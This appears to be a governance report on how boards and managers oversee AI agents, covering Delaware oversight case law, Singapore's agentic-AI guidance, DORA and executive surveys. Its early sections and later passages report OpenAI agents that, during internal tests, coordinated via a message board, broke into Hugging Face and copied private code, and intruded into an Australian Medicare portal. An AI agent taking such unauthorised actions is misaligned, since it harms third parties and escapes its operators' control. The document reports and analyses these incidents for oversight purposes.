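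On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Altman did not attend (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Kwon admitted that the company's initial responses "fell short" and that it should have told those affected much sooner (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). He also apologised and promised to report incidents immediately (Dynamic Business, *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*).

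### Time to escalate as a measure

The dates in both cases make it possible to measure how long information took to reach people who could use it.

| Interval | Hugging Face attack | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| From staff first seeing a message board to stopping the tests | About 54 days | Does not apply |
| From the intrusion to OpenAI connecting it with its own agents | 9 days | Up to 54 days |
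| From making that connection to telling the organisation affected | Same day | At least 29 days |

In the Hugging Face case, nearly all the delay was inside OpenAI, which informed Hugging Face on the day it found the link and told the public the day after. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took weeks to find the intrusion and then about another month to report it. One likely reason for the difference is that Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit, while nobody in Australia appears to have been looking. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that a company should set a deadline for telling outsiders, particularly when it is the only one that knows.

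OpenAI published its new escalation plan on 26 August, two weeks after its security team documented the Medicare intrusion and two weeks before anyone emailed Services Australia. The plan sets a 30-minute goal for internal alerts. It also mentions notifying affected parties "where appropriate" but sets no time limit for doing so.

The measure depends heavily on the starting date. OpenAI took 54 days to stop the tests, counting from May, when staff first saw a board, but that was an earlier board that agents had used in training. Counting from the alert of 27 June, it took 22 days. A company could make its figures look even better by counting from when somebody formally opens a case. It is safer to count from the first automated alert or sighting by an employee, and to record separately when the information reached a person with authority to stop the activity, when that person decided, and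 when the company told those affected.

Staff can also respond quickly and still make a bad decision. On 27 June, responders received an alert, found its source and decided what to do, which could look like a good result on a chart of response times. The company needs to review a sample of the alerts that staff closed without escalating, ideally including some that later turned out to matter.

Australia plans to make some of this reporting compulsory. In October, the parliamentary committee recommended independent safety audits and clear deadlines for reporting incidents, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that the government accepted all the recommendations of its own rapid review in November. AI companies would have to report cyber incidents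 and misaligned behaviour by their models immediately, and a new regulator could penalise them. The government plans to introduce the law in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic, which can currently choose whether to disclose intrusions by their agents, both told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report them.

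## Delaware's duty of oversight: what the law asks of directors and officers

American directors already have a legal duty to stay informed about serious risks, and for most large companies that duty comes from Delaware law. The corporate law of the state where a company is registered generally governs its directors and officers, wherever the company has its offices. About two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies by revenue are registered in Delaware, as are Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI's main business. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, the duty also covers companies that don't report to the SEC. Blue Bell, the ice-cream maker in one of the leading cases, was privately held, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*.

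Shareholders enforce the duty through a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. They normally have to ask the board to sue first. They can skip that step if at least half of the directors could not judge the request impartially, for example because they face a substantial likelihood of personal liability. Most oversight suits fail at this point, long before trial. The rulings therefore mostly address whether a complaint's allegations are strong enough to proceed, not whether they are true.

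### Caremark and Stone: two routes to liability

The modern duty dates from a case about payments to doctors. Caremark, a health-care company with about 7,000 employees, paid doctors for services such as consulting and research, and some of them prescribed its products or sent it patients. Federal law forbids paying for referrals of patients whose care the government funds. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million to the government and others. Its shareholders argued that the directors should have known what employees were doing.

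Chancellor William Allen thought the directors in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) had very probably done nothing wrong. The company had an internal audit plan and a guide to contracts that lawyers reviewed roughly every year, and experts had told the board that the company's practices were lawful, though open to challenge. Allen approved a settlement that gave the shareholders little more than promises of closer supervision.

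Allen's account of the duty mattered more than the result. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court had ruled that directors need not run a "corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing they have no reason to suspect. Allen read this narrowly and wrote that directors must at least try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system that gives them the information they need in time. He left the system's level of detail to their business judgement, and wrote that only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable.

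Ten years later, Justice Randy Holland (2006), in *Stone v. Ritter*, confirmed this standard for the Delaware Supreme Court and set out two routes to liability:

- The directors utterly failed to set up any reporting system or controls.
- They had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, and so kept themselves from learning about problems that needed their attention. In practice, shareholders usually try to show that the board ignored clear warning signs, which lawyers call red flags.

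On either route, directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their duty. The standard is this demanding partly because a Delaware company's charter can protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith.

The directors in *Stone* were not liable despite serious compliance failures at their bank, AmSouth. The bank, which had about 600 branches, held accounts for two men who were defrauding more than forty investors. At least one employee suspected something illegal in 2000, but the bank did not file the required suspicious activity reports in time. It paid $50 million in fines and penalties, and a federal agency concluded that its anti-money-laundering programme "lacked adequate board and management oversight".

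The court nevertheless dismissed the suit. AmSouth had a compliance department of nineteen people, whose head briefed the board every year, and the board's audit committee reviewed the programme every quarter. The shareholders conceded that no red flags had reached the directors. The law therefore treats having a bad reporting system very differently from having none. If a company had similar arrangements for its AI agents, its directors would be fairly safe from an oversight suit even if the agents caused a disaster.

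### Blue Bell and Boeing: risks central to the business

Blue Bell had no comparable system for food safety. In early 2015, its ice cream spread the bacterium listeria, and three people died. The company recalled all its products, closed all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. VanHofwegen's case brief *Marchand v. Barnhill* records the complaint's allegation that managers had received ten reports of listeria in the previous year, none of which reached the board or appeared in the minutes of that year's board meetings.

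In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because no board committee was responsible for food safety and no rule required managers to report on it to the directors at set times. Blue Bell's compliance with some food regulations did not show that the directors themselves were monitoring food safety. According to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties* (2019), a board that delegates compliance completely to managers may have failed to oversee it.

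The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. The phrase has since become a rough test of which risks need their own reporting line to the board. According to JD Supra, the lesson is that a court may infer a breach if the board's regular reports contain nothing about a mission-critical compliance issue.

At Boeing the critical risk was airplane safety. A program on the 737 MAX that pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed everyone on board. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn (2021) found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of failure. According to The D&O Diary (2021), the alleged failures were that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored red flags between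 the two crashes.

The Boeing case is a useful warning for other companies because its board was active. The board had five standing committees, and its audit committee discussed risk and received regular compliance reports. But no committee's charter mentioned airplane safety. According to the complaint, the audit committee never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX between the start of the plane's development and its grounding in 2019. A former director had said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. After the first crash, the directors allegedly accepted management's assurances instead of investigating. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers agreed to pay, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

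A company could easily repeat this mistake with AI agents. Its audit committee might receive a long quarterly report on technology risk, with pages on data breaches and old software, and never learn that agents now handle the company's most heavily regulated process.

### McDonald's: the officer's duty to report upward

In January 2023, a Delaware court held explicitly that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. The case, *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, concerned David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources until 2019. Shareholders alleged that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had himself harassed employees. Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster refused to dismiss the claim against him at that stage.

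An officer's duty usually covers only their own area. A head of human resources has to watch for harassment, for example, and a chief financial officer has to watch for false accounts. Each must deal with any problem they find or report it upward. Officers may also have to report a particularly glaring danger outside their area. Like directors, they are liable for oversight failures only if they acted in bad faith.

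For companies that use agents, the officers' duty could matter more than the directors' duty, because warnings reach officers sooner. Suppose a chief operating officer learns that two agents can approve each other's payments. She doesn't need a perfect remedy, but she can't knowingly leave the problem alone and keep it from the chief executive. The engineer who told her would not normally count as an officer, though his employer can still expect him to report problems.

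However, shareholders have trouble enforcing the officer's duty. In the Boeing case, Zurn dismissed the claims against the officers because the complaint did not show that the board was incapable of suing them. In March 2023, Laster dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors, who had responded to the harassment with outside consultants, new training and revised policies. The claim against Fairhurst then failed as well, because those directors could fairly decide whether the company should sue him. An officer who hides a warning from the board therefore faces a greater risk from the board than from shareholders.

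### SolarWinds and General Motors: the case against liability

The SolarWinds decision of September 2022 is probably the most useful precedent for directors sued over AI agents. SolarWinds sells software that companies use to manage their networks. Hackers, whom the American government linked to Russian intelligence, hid malicious code in an update that as many as 18,000 customers downloaded. Shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years before the attack became public.

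Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the suit, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in 2023. He accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the company, but the board had assigned the subject to two committees, one of which had received a briefing on it. The committees reported poorly to the full board, but that did not amount to bad faith. The complaint also did not show that SolarWinds itself had broken any law, only that outsiders had committed a crime against it.

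Delaware judges are wary of oversight claims about business risk, meaning the chance that a lawful activity will lose money. Allen had described a reporting system that covers business performance as well as legal compliance, but he tied liability to losses from breaking the law. He also wrote that a court may not hold directors liable for a decision it finds "stupid" or even "egregious" if they reached it through a rational process or in good faith. A board that studies the risks of a large group of agents and foolishly accepts them is therefore protected. But it can't knowingly accept lawbreaking, since Holland lists intent to violate the law as an example of bad faith. Glasscock left open whether an extreme failure to oversee a business risk could ever make directors liable.

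Directors can also escape liability because a warning never reached them. General Motors had a system for reporting defects, but for five years it failed to alert the directors to deadly faults in ignition switches. The courts still dismissed the shareholders' claims, according to the Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog. In many failures involving agents, engineers would probably know about a problem that no one had reported to the directors, as at General Motors.

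This part of the law does, to some extent, reward boards for staying ignorant, since a warning that never reaches them can't be a red flag. But Blue Bell's directors were in trouble because they had no system for hearing bad news. The McDonald's directors did hear it, and they were safe because they responded. A board that sets up reporting and honestly tries to deal with what it learns has little to fear from this duty, even if the attempt fails.

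### Which agent failures could lead to liability

These rulings concern doctors' fees, a bank fraud, food safety, airplane safety, harassment, hacking and ignition switches. None involves AI agents, so we can only reason by analogy about how Delaware courts would treat coordination risk. The failures in the table are hypothetical, and the results are estimates.

| Failure | What the board did | Likely result |
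|---|---|---|
| At a drug company, two agents each assume the other has reported serious side effects to the regulator, so nobody reports them | It never arranged to receive reports on drug safety | The suit could proceed, as in the Blue Bell case |
| At a bank, one agent closes the money-laundering alerts that another raises | Internal audit warned it a year ago, and it knowingly did nothing | The suit could proceed, and this is the strongest of the four |
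| At an insurer, claims wait between two agents until legal deadlines pass | It received regular compliance reports, but managers left this problem out | Dismissal, as in the AmSouth and General Motors cases |
| At a retailer, a pricing agent and a stock agent react to each other and sell goods at a loss | It knew of the risk and decided to accept it | Dismissal, because this is a business risk |

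The argument for liability is strongest when the agents do regulated work that is central to the business and the board has already heard of an incident. The technology matters less. A drug company's board needs reports on drug safety whether people or agents handle side effects, and using agents only changes what a good report has to contain. It would be harder to argue that coordination between agents is itself mission critical, except perhaps at a company whose main product is a system of agents.

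On the known facts, the Kiro outage would count as business risk, because nobody has reported a breach of law. Directors would also be unlikely to be liable for the false supplier in the payment example. A company could lose a great deal to such fraud, but it would be the victim of a crime, as in the SolarWinds case.

The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify because OpenAI's own agents broke in. That removes one of the grounds for dismissal in the SolarWinds case, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the law. American computer-crime law generally requires intent, and it is unclear whose intent would count when agents do something nobody at the company asked for. Companies may be more exposed under rules that penalize failures regardless of intent, as many reporting and licensing rules do.

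If OpenAI's directors did not know about the agents' message board before the attack, a suit over the attack itself would look much like the General Motors case, especially as the board had a safety committee. After 21 July, no director could plausibly claim ignorance, and a board that then let similar tests run without asking questions would be in roughly the same position as Boeing's directors between the two crashes. OpenAI's pauses suggest that the company responded, but the board's role in them isn't public.

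A company may also not know who is responsible for its agents. A law firm's guide for boards on Mondaq describes a hypothetical company where the operations chief sponsors one AI system, the technology chief approves another, and business units install their own chatbots. After a customer complains, no executive can say which models are in use or who can shut them down. Under Delaware law, that confusion would not by itself make the directors liable, but if the systems handled a critical, regulated activity, it would be good evidence that nobody had been reporting to the board about them. The guide recommends putting AI on the agenda of every board meeting, which is more than Delaware law requires.

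### Suits over AI and demands for records

Shareholders can also sue over what a company told investors about its AI. In June 2025, for example, Apple shareholders sued, claiming the company had misled them about how soon it could add advanced AI features to Siri. That is a federal securities claim, which depends on misleading statements, whereas an oversight claim depends on what the directors did to stay informed, which outsiders usually can't see.

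Shareholders can demand to inspect a company's books and records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute. They need a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, which press reports of a serious failure might help to supply. In the Blue Bell case, shareholders used the board's minutes to show what the directors had not discussed. Missing records can also hurt directors. According to Weil (2021), Zurn considered it reasonable to infer in the Boeing case that information clearing the directors did not exist if the documents the company handed over contained none.

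An amendment of March 2025 generally limits these inspections to formal records, such as minutes and the papers given to directors, so shareholders will find it harder to obtain engineers' messages about a misbehaving agent. It also makes the formal record more important for directors. If a board spent an hour questioning executives about an incident involving agents, but the minutes record only "technology update received", a court may see little sign of oversight.

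CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advises boards to keep records of their oversight that they can hand over. This advice comes from a firm that advises companies, and it could encourage paperwork for its own sake. But minutes that record what the directors asked, what they decided and when they expect an answer would also help the people who have to act on them.

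### Relying on reports that a machine wrote

Directors can't inspect a company's AI agents themselves, so they have to rely on what others tell them. Delaware law protects them when they rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, employees and board committees. It also protects good-faith reliance on outside experts if the directors reasonably believe the expert is competent in the subject and the company chose the expert with reasonable care. Caremark's board benefited from this protection because Allen saw no evidence that it had relied on expert advice unreasonably.

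This rule does not clearly cover AI systems. Another law firm's article on Mondaq argues that the rule assumes human expertise and accountability, and that AI is not a "person" who can exercise professional judgement or take legal responsibility. Directors therefore have to rely on the people who use and check the AI, not directly on its output. The article adds that directors should understand how AI contributed to what they are reading and where the AI is uncertain.

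This reading is sensible but omits the statute's protection for good-faith reliance on the company's own records. Suppose a monitoring agent reads the logs of a company's other agents and writes a monthly summary for the board. If the chief risk officer checks a sample of the logs, corrects the summary and presents it as her own report, the directors are probably protected. If the summary goes straight to the directors, a lawyer could still argue that it is a company record. That argument seems reasonable for a plain list of payments and much weaker for the agent's opinion that the payments look safe.

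Directors have good reason to ask who checked such a summary, and how, given the weaknesses of the AI manager in Anthropic's shop and of METR's AI reviewer.

A director who carelessly relied on such a summary would probably not have to pay damages, because carelessness is not bad faith and most large companies' charters protect directors against claims for carelessness. But if internal audit told the board that the monitoring agent was missing serious incidents, directors who knowingly kept relying on it alone would be ignoring a red flag about the reporting system itself.

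## Singapore's guidance on agents: what boards and managers answer for

Delaware's courts expect directors to have a reporting system for central risks but let them decide what it contains. Two authorities in Singapore have given more detailed guidance on AI. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital sector, wrote a framework for any company that deploys agents. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines for banks, insurers and other financial institutions. Under both documents, a company is responsible for what its agents do. Because MAS supervises the institutions its guidelines cover, the guidelines will be harder to ignore than IMDA's framework.

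### IMDA's framework for any company

Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, launched IMDA's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), calls it the world's first comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly. Companies can choose whether to follow it, but they remain legally accountable for their agents' actions either way, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework covers both agents built in-house and those from outside suppliers.

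Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* lists its four steps:

1. Assess the risks and limit the agents' powers.
2. Make humans accountable at critical points.
3. Apply technical controls throughout an agent's life.
4. Help users act responsibly, through transparency and training.

IMDA suggests dividing responsibility for agents among leaders, product teams, security staff and users. Leaders decide what the company wants agents for and which uses it permits. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents, security staff set the basic protections, and users follow the company's policies and attend training. A company still has to split the leaders' part between directors and executives. The limits on agents' powers seem the best place to start, because they reflect the company's risk appetite. A board could reasonably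 decide that no agent may move customers' money without a person's approval, and let executives choose which agents the company uses and which tools those agents can use.

Human approval is part of the second step. IMDA wants companies to define checkpoints where a person must approve an agent's action before it goes ahead, particularly if the action has high stakes or is hard to reverse. Fintech News Singapore points out that agents can update databases and make payments, and either could need a checkpoint. IMDA also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well so far. This bias weakens a checkpoint the longer an agent goes without a visible mistake, which is a good reason to keep testing approvers with planted errors.

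Smart Cities World's *Singapore launches governance framework for agentic AI* repeats the framework's message that humans are ultimately accountable, but that message doesn't specify which humans. A company could satisfy it by blaming the clerk who clicked "approve", although she didn't choose the agent's permissions or the number of requests in her queue. The manager who chose the permissions and workload should answer for them, even if the clerk also made a mistake.

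A similar problem arises with suppliers. A contract can require a supplier to hand over logs, announce changes to its model, fix faults by a deadline and pay for some of the damage. But the company still has to answer to its own customers, so whoever signs the contract needs to know what the company can check for itself.

IMDA recommends that when several agents act together, enterprises test the whole system as well as each agent. Reid and colleagues reached the same conclusion. This is sound advice, but a test before launch doesn't settle who must act when two departments' agents later interfere with each other.

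### MAS's guidelines for financial institutions

MAS issued its final guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026, after consulting on a draft from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents. They are not law, so a bank that departs from them commits no offence, but MAS can take the departure into account when it judges how risky the bank is.

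Institutions have until 7 October 2027 to meet the first half of the guidelines, which covers oversight and the systems for finding and rating AI. The second half, which includes testing, human oversight, cybersecurity and suppliers, follows a year later. A bank could therefore list an agent in 2027, a year before MAS expects it to meet the new standards for testing that agent. This order makes some sense because a bank can't control agents it doesn't know about. MAS's older guidelines on technology risk still apply in the meantime.

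The board and senior management share responsibility for setting the risk appetite for AI, along with policies and procedures, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. They must also review the policies and risks regularly and set up internal reporting for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* lists a clear division of oversight between the board and senior management among the expectations for 2027. Without that division, each group can assume the other is handling a shared duty.

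MAS also expects institutions to keep an inventory of their AI that records the systems and models in use, their approved uses, the training data and the people accountable. The 2025 draft also asked for each system's dependencies, its risk rating and whether anyone had validated it, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*. The dependencies are the most valuable entry for coordination risk, as they are in COSO's inventory.

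The institution then assesses materiality, meaning how much the risk of each use matters. The draft proposed assessing it by impact, complexity and reliance, with one rating before controls and one after. Under the final guidelines, institutions should consider factors such as the consequences of poor performance and how much autonomy the system has. If poor performance is unlikely to do material harm, as with drafting emails or summarising internal meetings, basic policies are enough, such as a ban on entering confidential information. MAS expects much stricter controls for lending decisions and insurance underwriting.

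The guidance so far has little that is specific to agents. MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on them would be useful. Its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, has said that institutions "must be able to ensure" that agents stay within users' instructions, company policy and risk limits (Tan, 2026, *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*). MAS and industry participants have also published a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, with open-source software that firms can use to experiment with its approach.

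Chia also warned about agents that a bank doesn't own. Customers' agents may move money faster, and for smaller gains, than the customers would themselves. Thousands of them could react to the same interest rate within minutes without communicating. A bank can't set the permissions of its customers' agents, so its board would instead have to decide how much cash the bank should keep available.

MAS also helped a group of 24 banks, insurers and other firms write a toolkit, completed in March 2026, with a 26-page handbook for executives, a 173-page handbook for the people who do the work, and a set of case studies. The Business Times' *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* describes how DBS, a Singaporean bank, keeps all its AI models in a central register and extends accountability for their use up to the board. The case study is the bank's own account of its controls, so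 it is more useful as a model to copy than as evidence that the controls work.

### What the industry wanted changed

The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade body with about 150 members, supported the draft's aims but asked for many changes (ASIFMA, 2026). MAS met some of these requests in its final position, though other respondents had raised several of the same points.

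| ASIFMA's request in January | MAS's position in October |
|---|---|
| Do not require a new AI committee | An institution can use its existing structures if they oversee AI adequately and coordinate across departments |
| Ask less of low-risk uses | Basic policies are enough where material harm is unlikely |
| Leave out AI that suppliers use to deliver their own services | Institutions stay accountable for third-party AI in the services they deliver |
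| Consider more time or a phased start | The second half starts a year after the first |
| Give more guidance on systems of several agents | MAS will consult on agents in 2027 |

MAS was right to drop the committee requirement. An AI committee that doesn't control the lending process may not have the power to change a lending agent. A risk committee that already oversees lending is more likely to have that power, though its members may need help understanding the agent.

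ASIFMA also called the board's duties too granular. It wanted boards to set the tone, strategy and risk appetite, and to delegate detailed implementation to committees and senior management. Directors can't supervise agents day to day, but they need regular reports on whether managers keep to the risk appetite, or they could repeat the mistake alleged against Boeing's board.

ASIFMA asked whether a bank must list several agents separately in its inventory if they run on one underlying system, and warned that this could make the inventory unmanageable. That is a fair worry for a bank whose programming tools start and stop hundreds of agents a day. However, a single entry for the whole system would hide the connections that matter for coordination risk. A bank could instead make one entry for each business process and list under it the types of agent involved, their owners, and the records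 they read and change. The software that runs the agents can log the individual copies.

Most of ASIFMA's members also opposed using complexity to sort risks. They argued that a simple model can seriously harm customers while a complicated internal tool may be harmless, and that the measure becomes less useful if every agent counts as complex. Both arguments are good for a tool that works alone. With several agents, though, the number of connections does affect the risk, because a harmless agent can supply information to one that lends money.

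ASIFMA also asked that banks be allowed to move small pilots into deployment before they had finished evaluating and testing them, which would add to coordination risk. This may be fine for a tool that summarises research, but it is much riskier for agents that can change shared records. OpenAI's experience with Hugging Face is a warning that agents can do serious damage even during an internal test.

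ASIFMA wanted broad principles for most of the guidelines but more direction on how risks grow along a chain of agents. The two requests are compatible, because banks have decades of experience with suppliers and committees but very little with chains of agents. The 2027 consultation is a good opportunity for MAS to provide that direction, though many banks will probably have built such chains before any new guidance takes effect.

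### A bank agent that raises credit limits

Suppose a bank uses an agent to answer requests for higher credit-card limits. The agent reads the request, the customer's repayment history and the income on file. It can raise a limit by up to S$2,000 and sends larger requests to a credit officer. MAS lists lending decisions among the uses that need strict controls, so basic policies would not be enough.

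MAS doesn't assign each decision about such an agent to a particular level. This is one way to do it:

| Decision | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| May agents lend without a person's approval, and how much in total? | Board |
| Should the bank use this agent, and is S$2,000 the right limit? | Head of retail lending |
| How material is the risk, before and after controls? | Risk staff outside the lending department |
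| Which records can the agent read and change? | Engineers, within limits that the head of lending sets |
| Should this customer get more than S$2,000? | Credit officer |
| Do the controls work? | Internal audit, which reports to the board |

The board decides on the total because each increase is too small to concern a director. If the agent grants 3,000 increases a month at an average of S$1,500, it extends S$4.5 million in new credit a month, or S$54 million a year. An executive who considered only the S$2,000 limit could easily overlook that total.

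Now suppose the operations department has its own agent, which reads the payslips customers upload. It marks an income as "verified" if the payslip is legible and the name matches the account. The lending department assumes that "verified" means somebody has confirmed the income with the employer. A customer who edits the figure on a payslip can therefore get a higher limit. If 4 per cent of the increases depend on altered payslips, the bank extends S$180,000 of credit a month on false information.

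Both agents stay within their instructions and limits, so they could meet the standard Chia described. An inventory might reveal the problem, but only if the lending agent's entry lists the payslip agent and defines "verified". An entry reading "income database" would be accurate but unhelpful. As with COSO's invoice-reading tool, the materiality assessment could also go wrong if the operations department ignores how heavily the lending agent relies on the result.

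The head of lending could sensibly own the whole process, including what counts as "verified", because her department suffers the loss. She would need the authority to demand changes to an agent that operations owns. If operations refused, the dispute would have to go to an executive above both departments.

### Advice, a responsible board and a named manager

In 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) also issued guidance on agentic AI. It is advice, so it can help a bank's engineers but doesn't make any director or manager answerable for the altered payslips. Standard security measures, such as separate identities and narrow permissions, wouldn't reveal the problem, because neither agent exceeds its permissions.

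The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to most kinds of financial firm since January 2025. Article 5 makes a firm's management body (its board) ultimately responsible for managing technology risk. Its members must approve the firm's tolerance for that risk, set clear roles, and approve the policy on technology suppliers. They must also keep their own knowledge up to date and have reporting channels for at least the major technology incidents.

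Under DORA, the management body is responsible for a technology risk even when it falls between two departments, because it oversees both. But the directors might never hear about the payslips. Both agents work as their owners intended and no system goes down, so staff could easily record the bad loans as ordinary credit losses. A slow loss like this might also never count as a major technology incident.

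Under Britain's senior managers regime, banks must give regulators a statement of what each senior manager is responsible for and a map of how those responsibilities fit together. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. When the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 after finding that he had not done enough to make sure the main supplier was ready.

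In the TSB case, a manager relied too much on the other side's assurances in a handover between two organisations, though no AI agents were involved. The head of lending in the example makes a similar mistake if she accepts "verified" without asking what it means. With operations and lending under different senior managers, each manager could still blame the other's area for the failure. The regime is strongest if the bank makes one of them responsible for the whole process from request to loan.

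Of the three, DORA most reliably makes somebody above both owners responsible. The British regime gives a particular manager more reason to look for the gap before it causes a loss, because she could be fined personally. Neither sets out how to find the gap. MAS's inventory comes closer to doing so, if the bank records what each agent relies on. The bank could then confirm the problem by sending an altered payslip through both agents in a test.

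That test is harder if an outside supplier runs the payslip agent, since the supplier may refuse to take part or change its agent the following week. MAS still holds the bank accountable. MAS says a bank that can't bring the risk within its appetite should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. The head of lending could limit it fairly quickly by sending every increase that depends on the supplier's check to a credit officer. Reviewing 3,000 requests a month at five minutes each would take about 250 hours of officers' time, so she might need the chief executive's approval for the extra staff.

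## The argument for taking coordination risk to the board, and the objections

The dispute over altered payslips in the credit-limit example could go to an executive above both departments. The argument for going one level higher, to the board, has five premises:

1. A chain of agents can cross departments, and then no single engineering team owns it.
2. Companies reward the people who deploy agents for speed.
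3. A company can't reverse some of the losses that a chain of agents can cause.
4. Only executives can stop a process that several departments need.
5. Only the board sets the company's risk appetite and hears from internal audit independently of management.

If all five hold, each important process should have an executive responsible for its coordination risk, and the board should limit how much of that risk executives may accept and check that they stay within the limit. *The Agentic Governance Gap* (Chatterjee, 2026) similarly argues, without offering data, that governing agents begins with the board and that executives must define which decisions an agent may make unsupervised.

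The premises about ownership and stopping a process justify involving executives, but not the board. The case for the board depends on the premises about speed and independent audit, which are reasons not to let executives supervise themselves. The premise about irreversible losses helps identify which processes are worth a board's time.

### How well the premises hold up

The premise about irreversible losses has the best support. Amazon could restore Cost Explorer, but not the orders it lost when its shopping site failed. Hugging Face could shut the agents out, but they had already copied its private code. However, a loss also has to be large to concern a board. A company that earns $40 million a year would hardly notice the $4,800 payment to a false supplier, even if it could never recover the money.

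There is decent evidence that companies struggle to keep track of who owns their AI. In a survey by IBM (2026), two-thirds of technology chiefs said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control, and 70 per cent said teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track. These answers cover AI and technology in general, so they don't show how often a chain of agents lacks an owner. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q3 2026* (2026) found that 31 per cent of organisations still experimenting with AI had a formal way to manage it across several functions, compared with 86 per cent of those that reported an established return on investment. Many companies probably start connecting agents before anyone has the job of managing them across departments.

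The premise about speed is plausible but partly assumed, since the software firm that told its engineers to double their output is only one company. In a second survey, IBM asked executives what they do when they want to deploy AI faster than their governance is ready for. 56 per cent said they continue "within agreed risk limits", and a third said they wait. A sensible board would want companies to continue within agreed limits, provided the limits cover what agents do together.

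Boards can also add to the pressure. In KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), 24 per cent of senior leaders said that pressure to demonstrate value to investors or their board was a great concern for their AI strategy, up from 19 per cent a quarter earlier. Directors who ask for faster returns may not be much more cautious than the executives they supervise. They need reports from people whose bonuses don't depend on deploying agents, which is the main reason to involve internal audit.

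The premise about stopping a process is too strong. Reid and colleagues want reviewers of agents' work to have the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow or revoke access to a tool. OpenAI now expects its response teams to pause an activity if they can't quickly show that an alert is false. Staff can therefore stop the payment agents for an hour, but an executive should decide whether to keep them off for a week while suppliers wait for their money.

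Internal audit reports to the board independently almost by definition, though the board doesn't always set the risk appetite alone. Singapore's guidelines, for example, give that job to the board and senior management together. The argument makes a bigger assumption that directors will do something useful with what they hear. Boeing's directors allegedly accepted management's assurances after the first crash. At Barings, the auditors' report went to senior managers, and nobody can know whether a fully informed board would have removed Leeson from the back office.

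### What the surveys can show

In the large surveys of 2026, managers report what their own companies do. A better study would compare losses at companies that take coordination risk to their boards with losses at similar companies that don't.

IBM's second survey, *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), came out on 14 October. Censuswide, a polling firm, questioned 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Eighty per cent said an AI-related incident had reached their "board or C-suite" in the past year. The figure can't show how many boards heard of an incident, because the C-suite is the group of top executives, and an incident that reached only the chief technology officer, for example, would count. The respondents were also executive managers themselves,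 so some incidents may have counted simply because the respondents knew about them.

IBM also uses "incident" broadly, to include agent failures, exposed data, wrong decisions by AI and security breaches. It doesn't report how many incidents involved several agents.

Forty per cent of the organisations where an incident went that high changed their AI policy or framework in response. IBM treats this as a sign that governance is lagging, but some of the rest may have fixed the fault without needing a new policy. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, rightly points out that these figures come from executives' reports, not an independent audit of failures.

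IBM also found that 98 per cent of the executives' organisations had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. Yet when asked who was responsible for bad outcomes from agents, only 17 per cent named the chief information or technology officer, the most common answer. Some of this variation is probably confusion, but companies can also differ from one another while each has a clear answer. For example, a bank may choose its chief risk officer and a retailer its head of operations.

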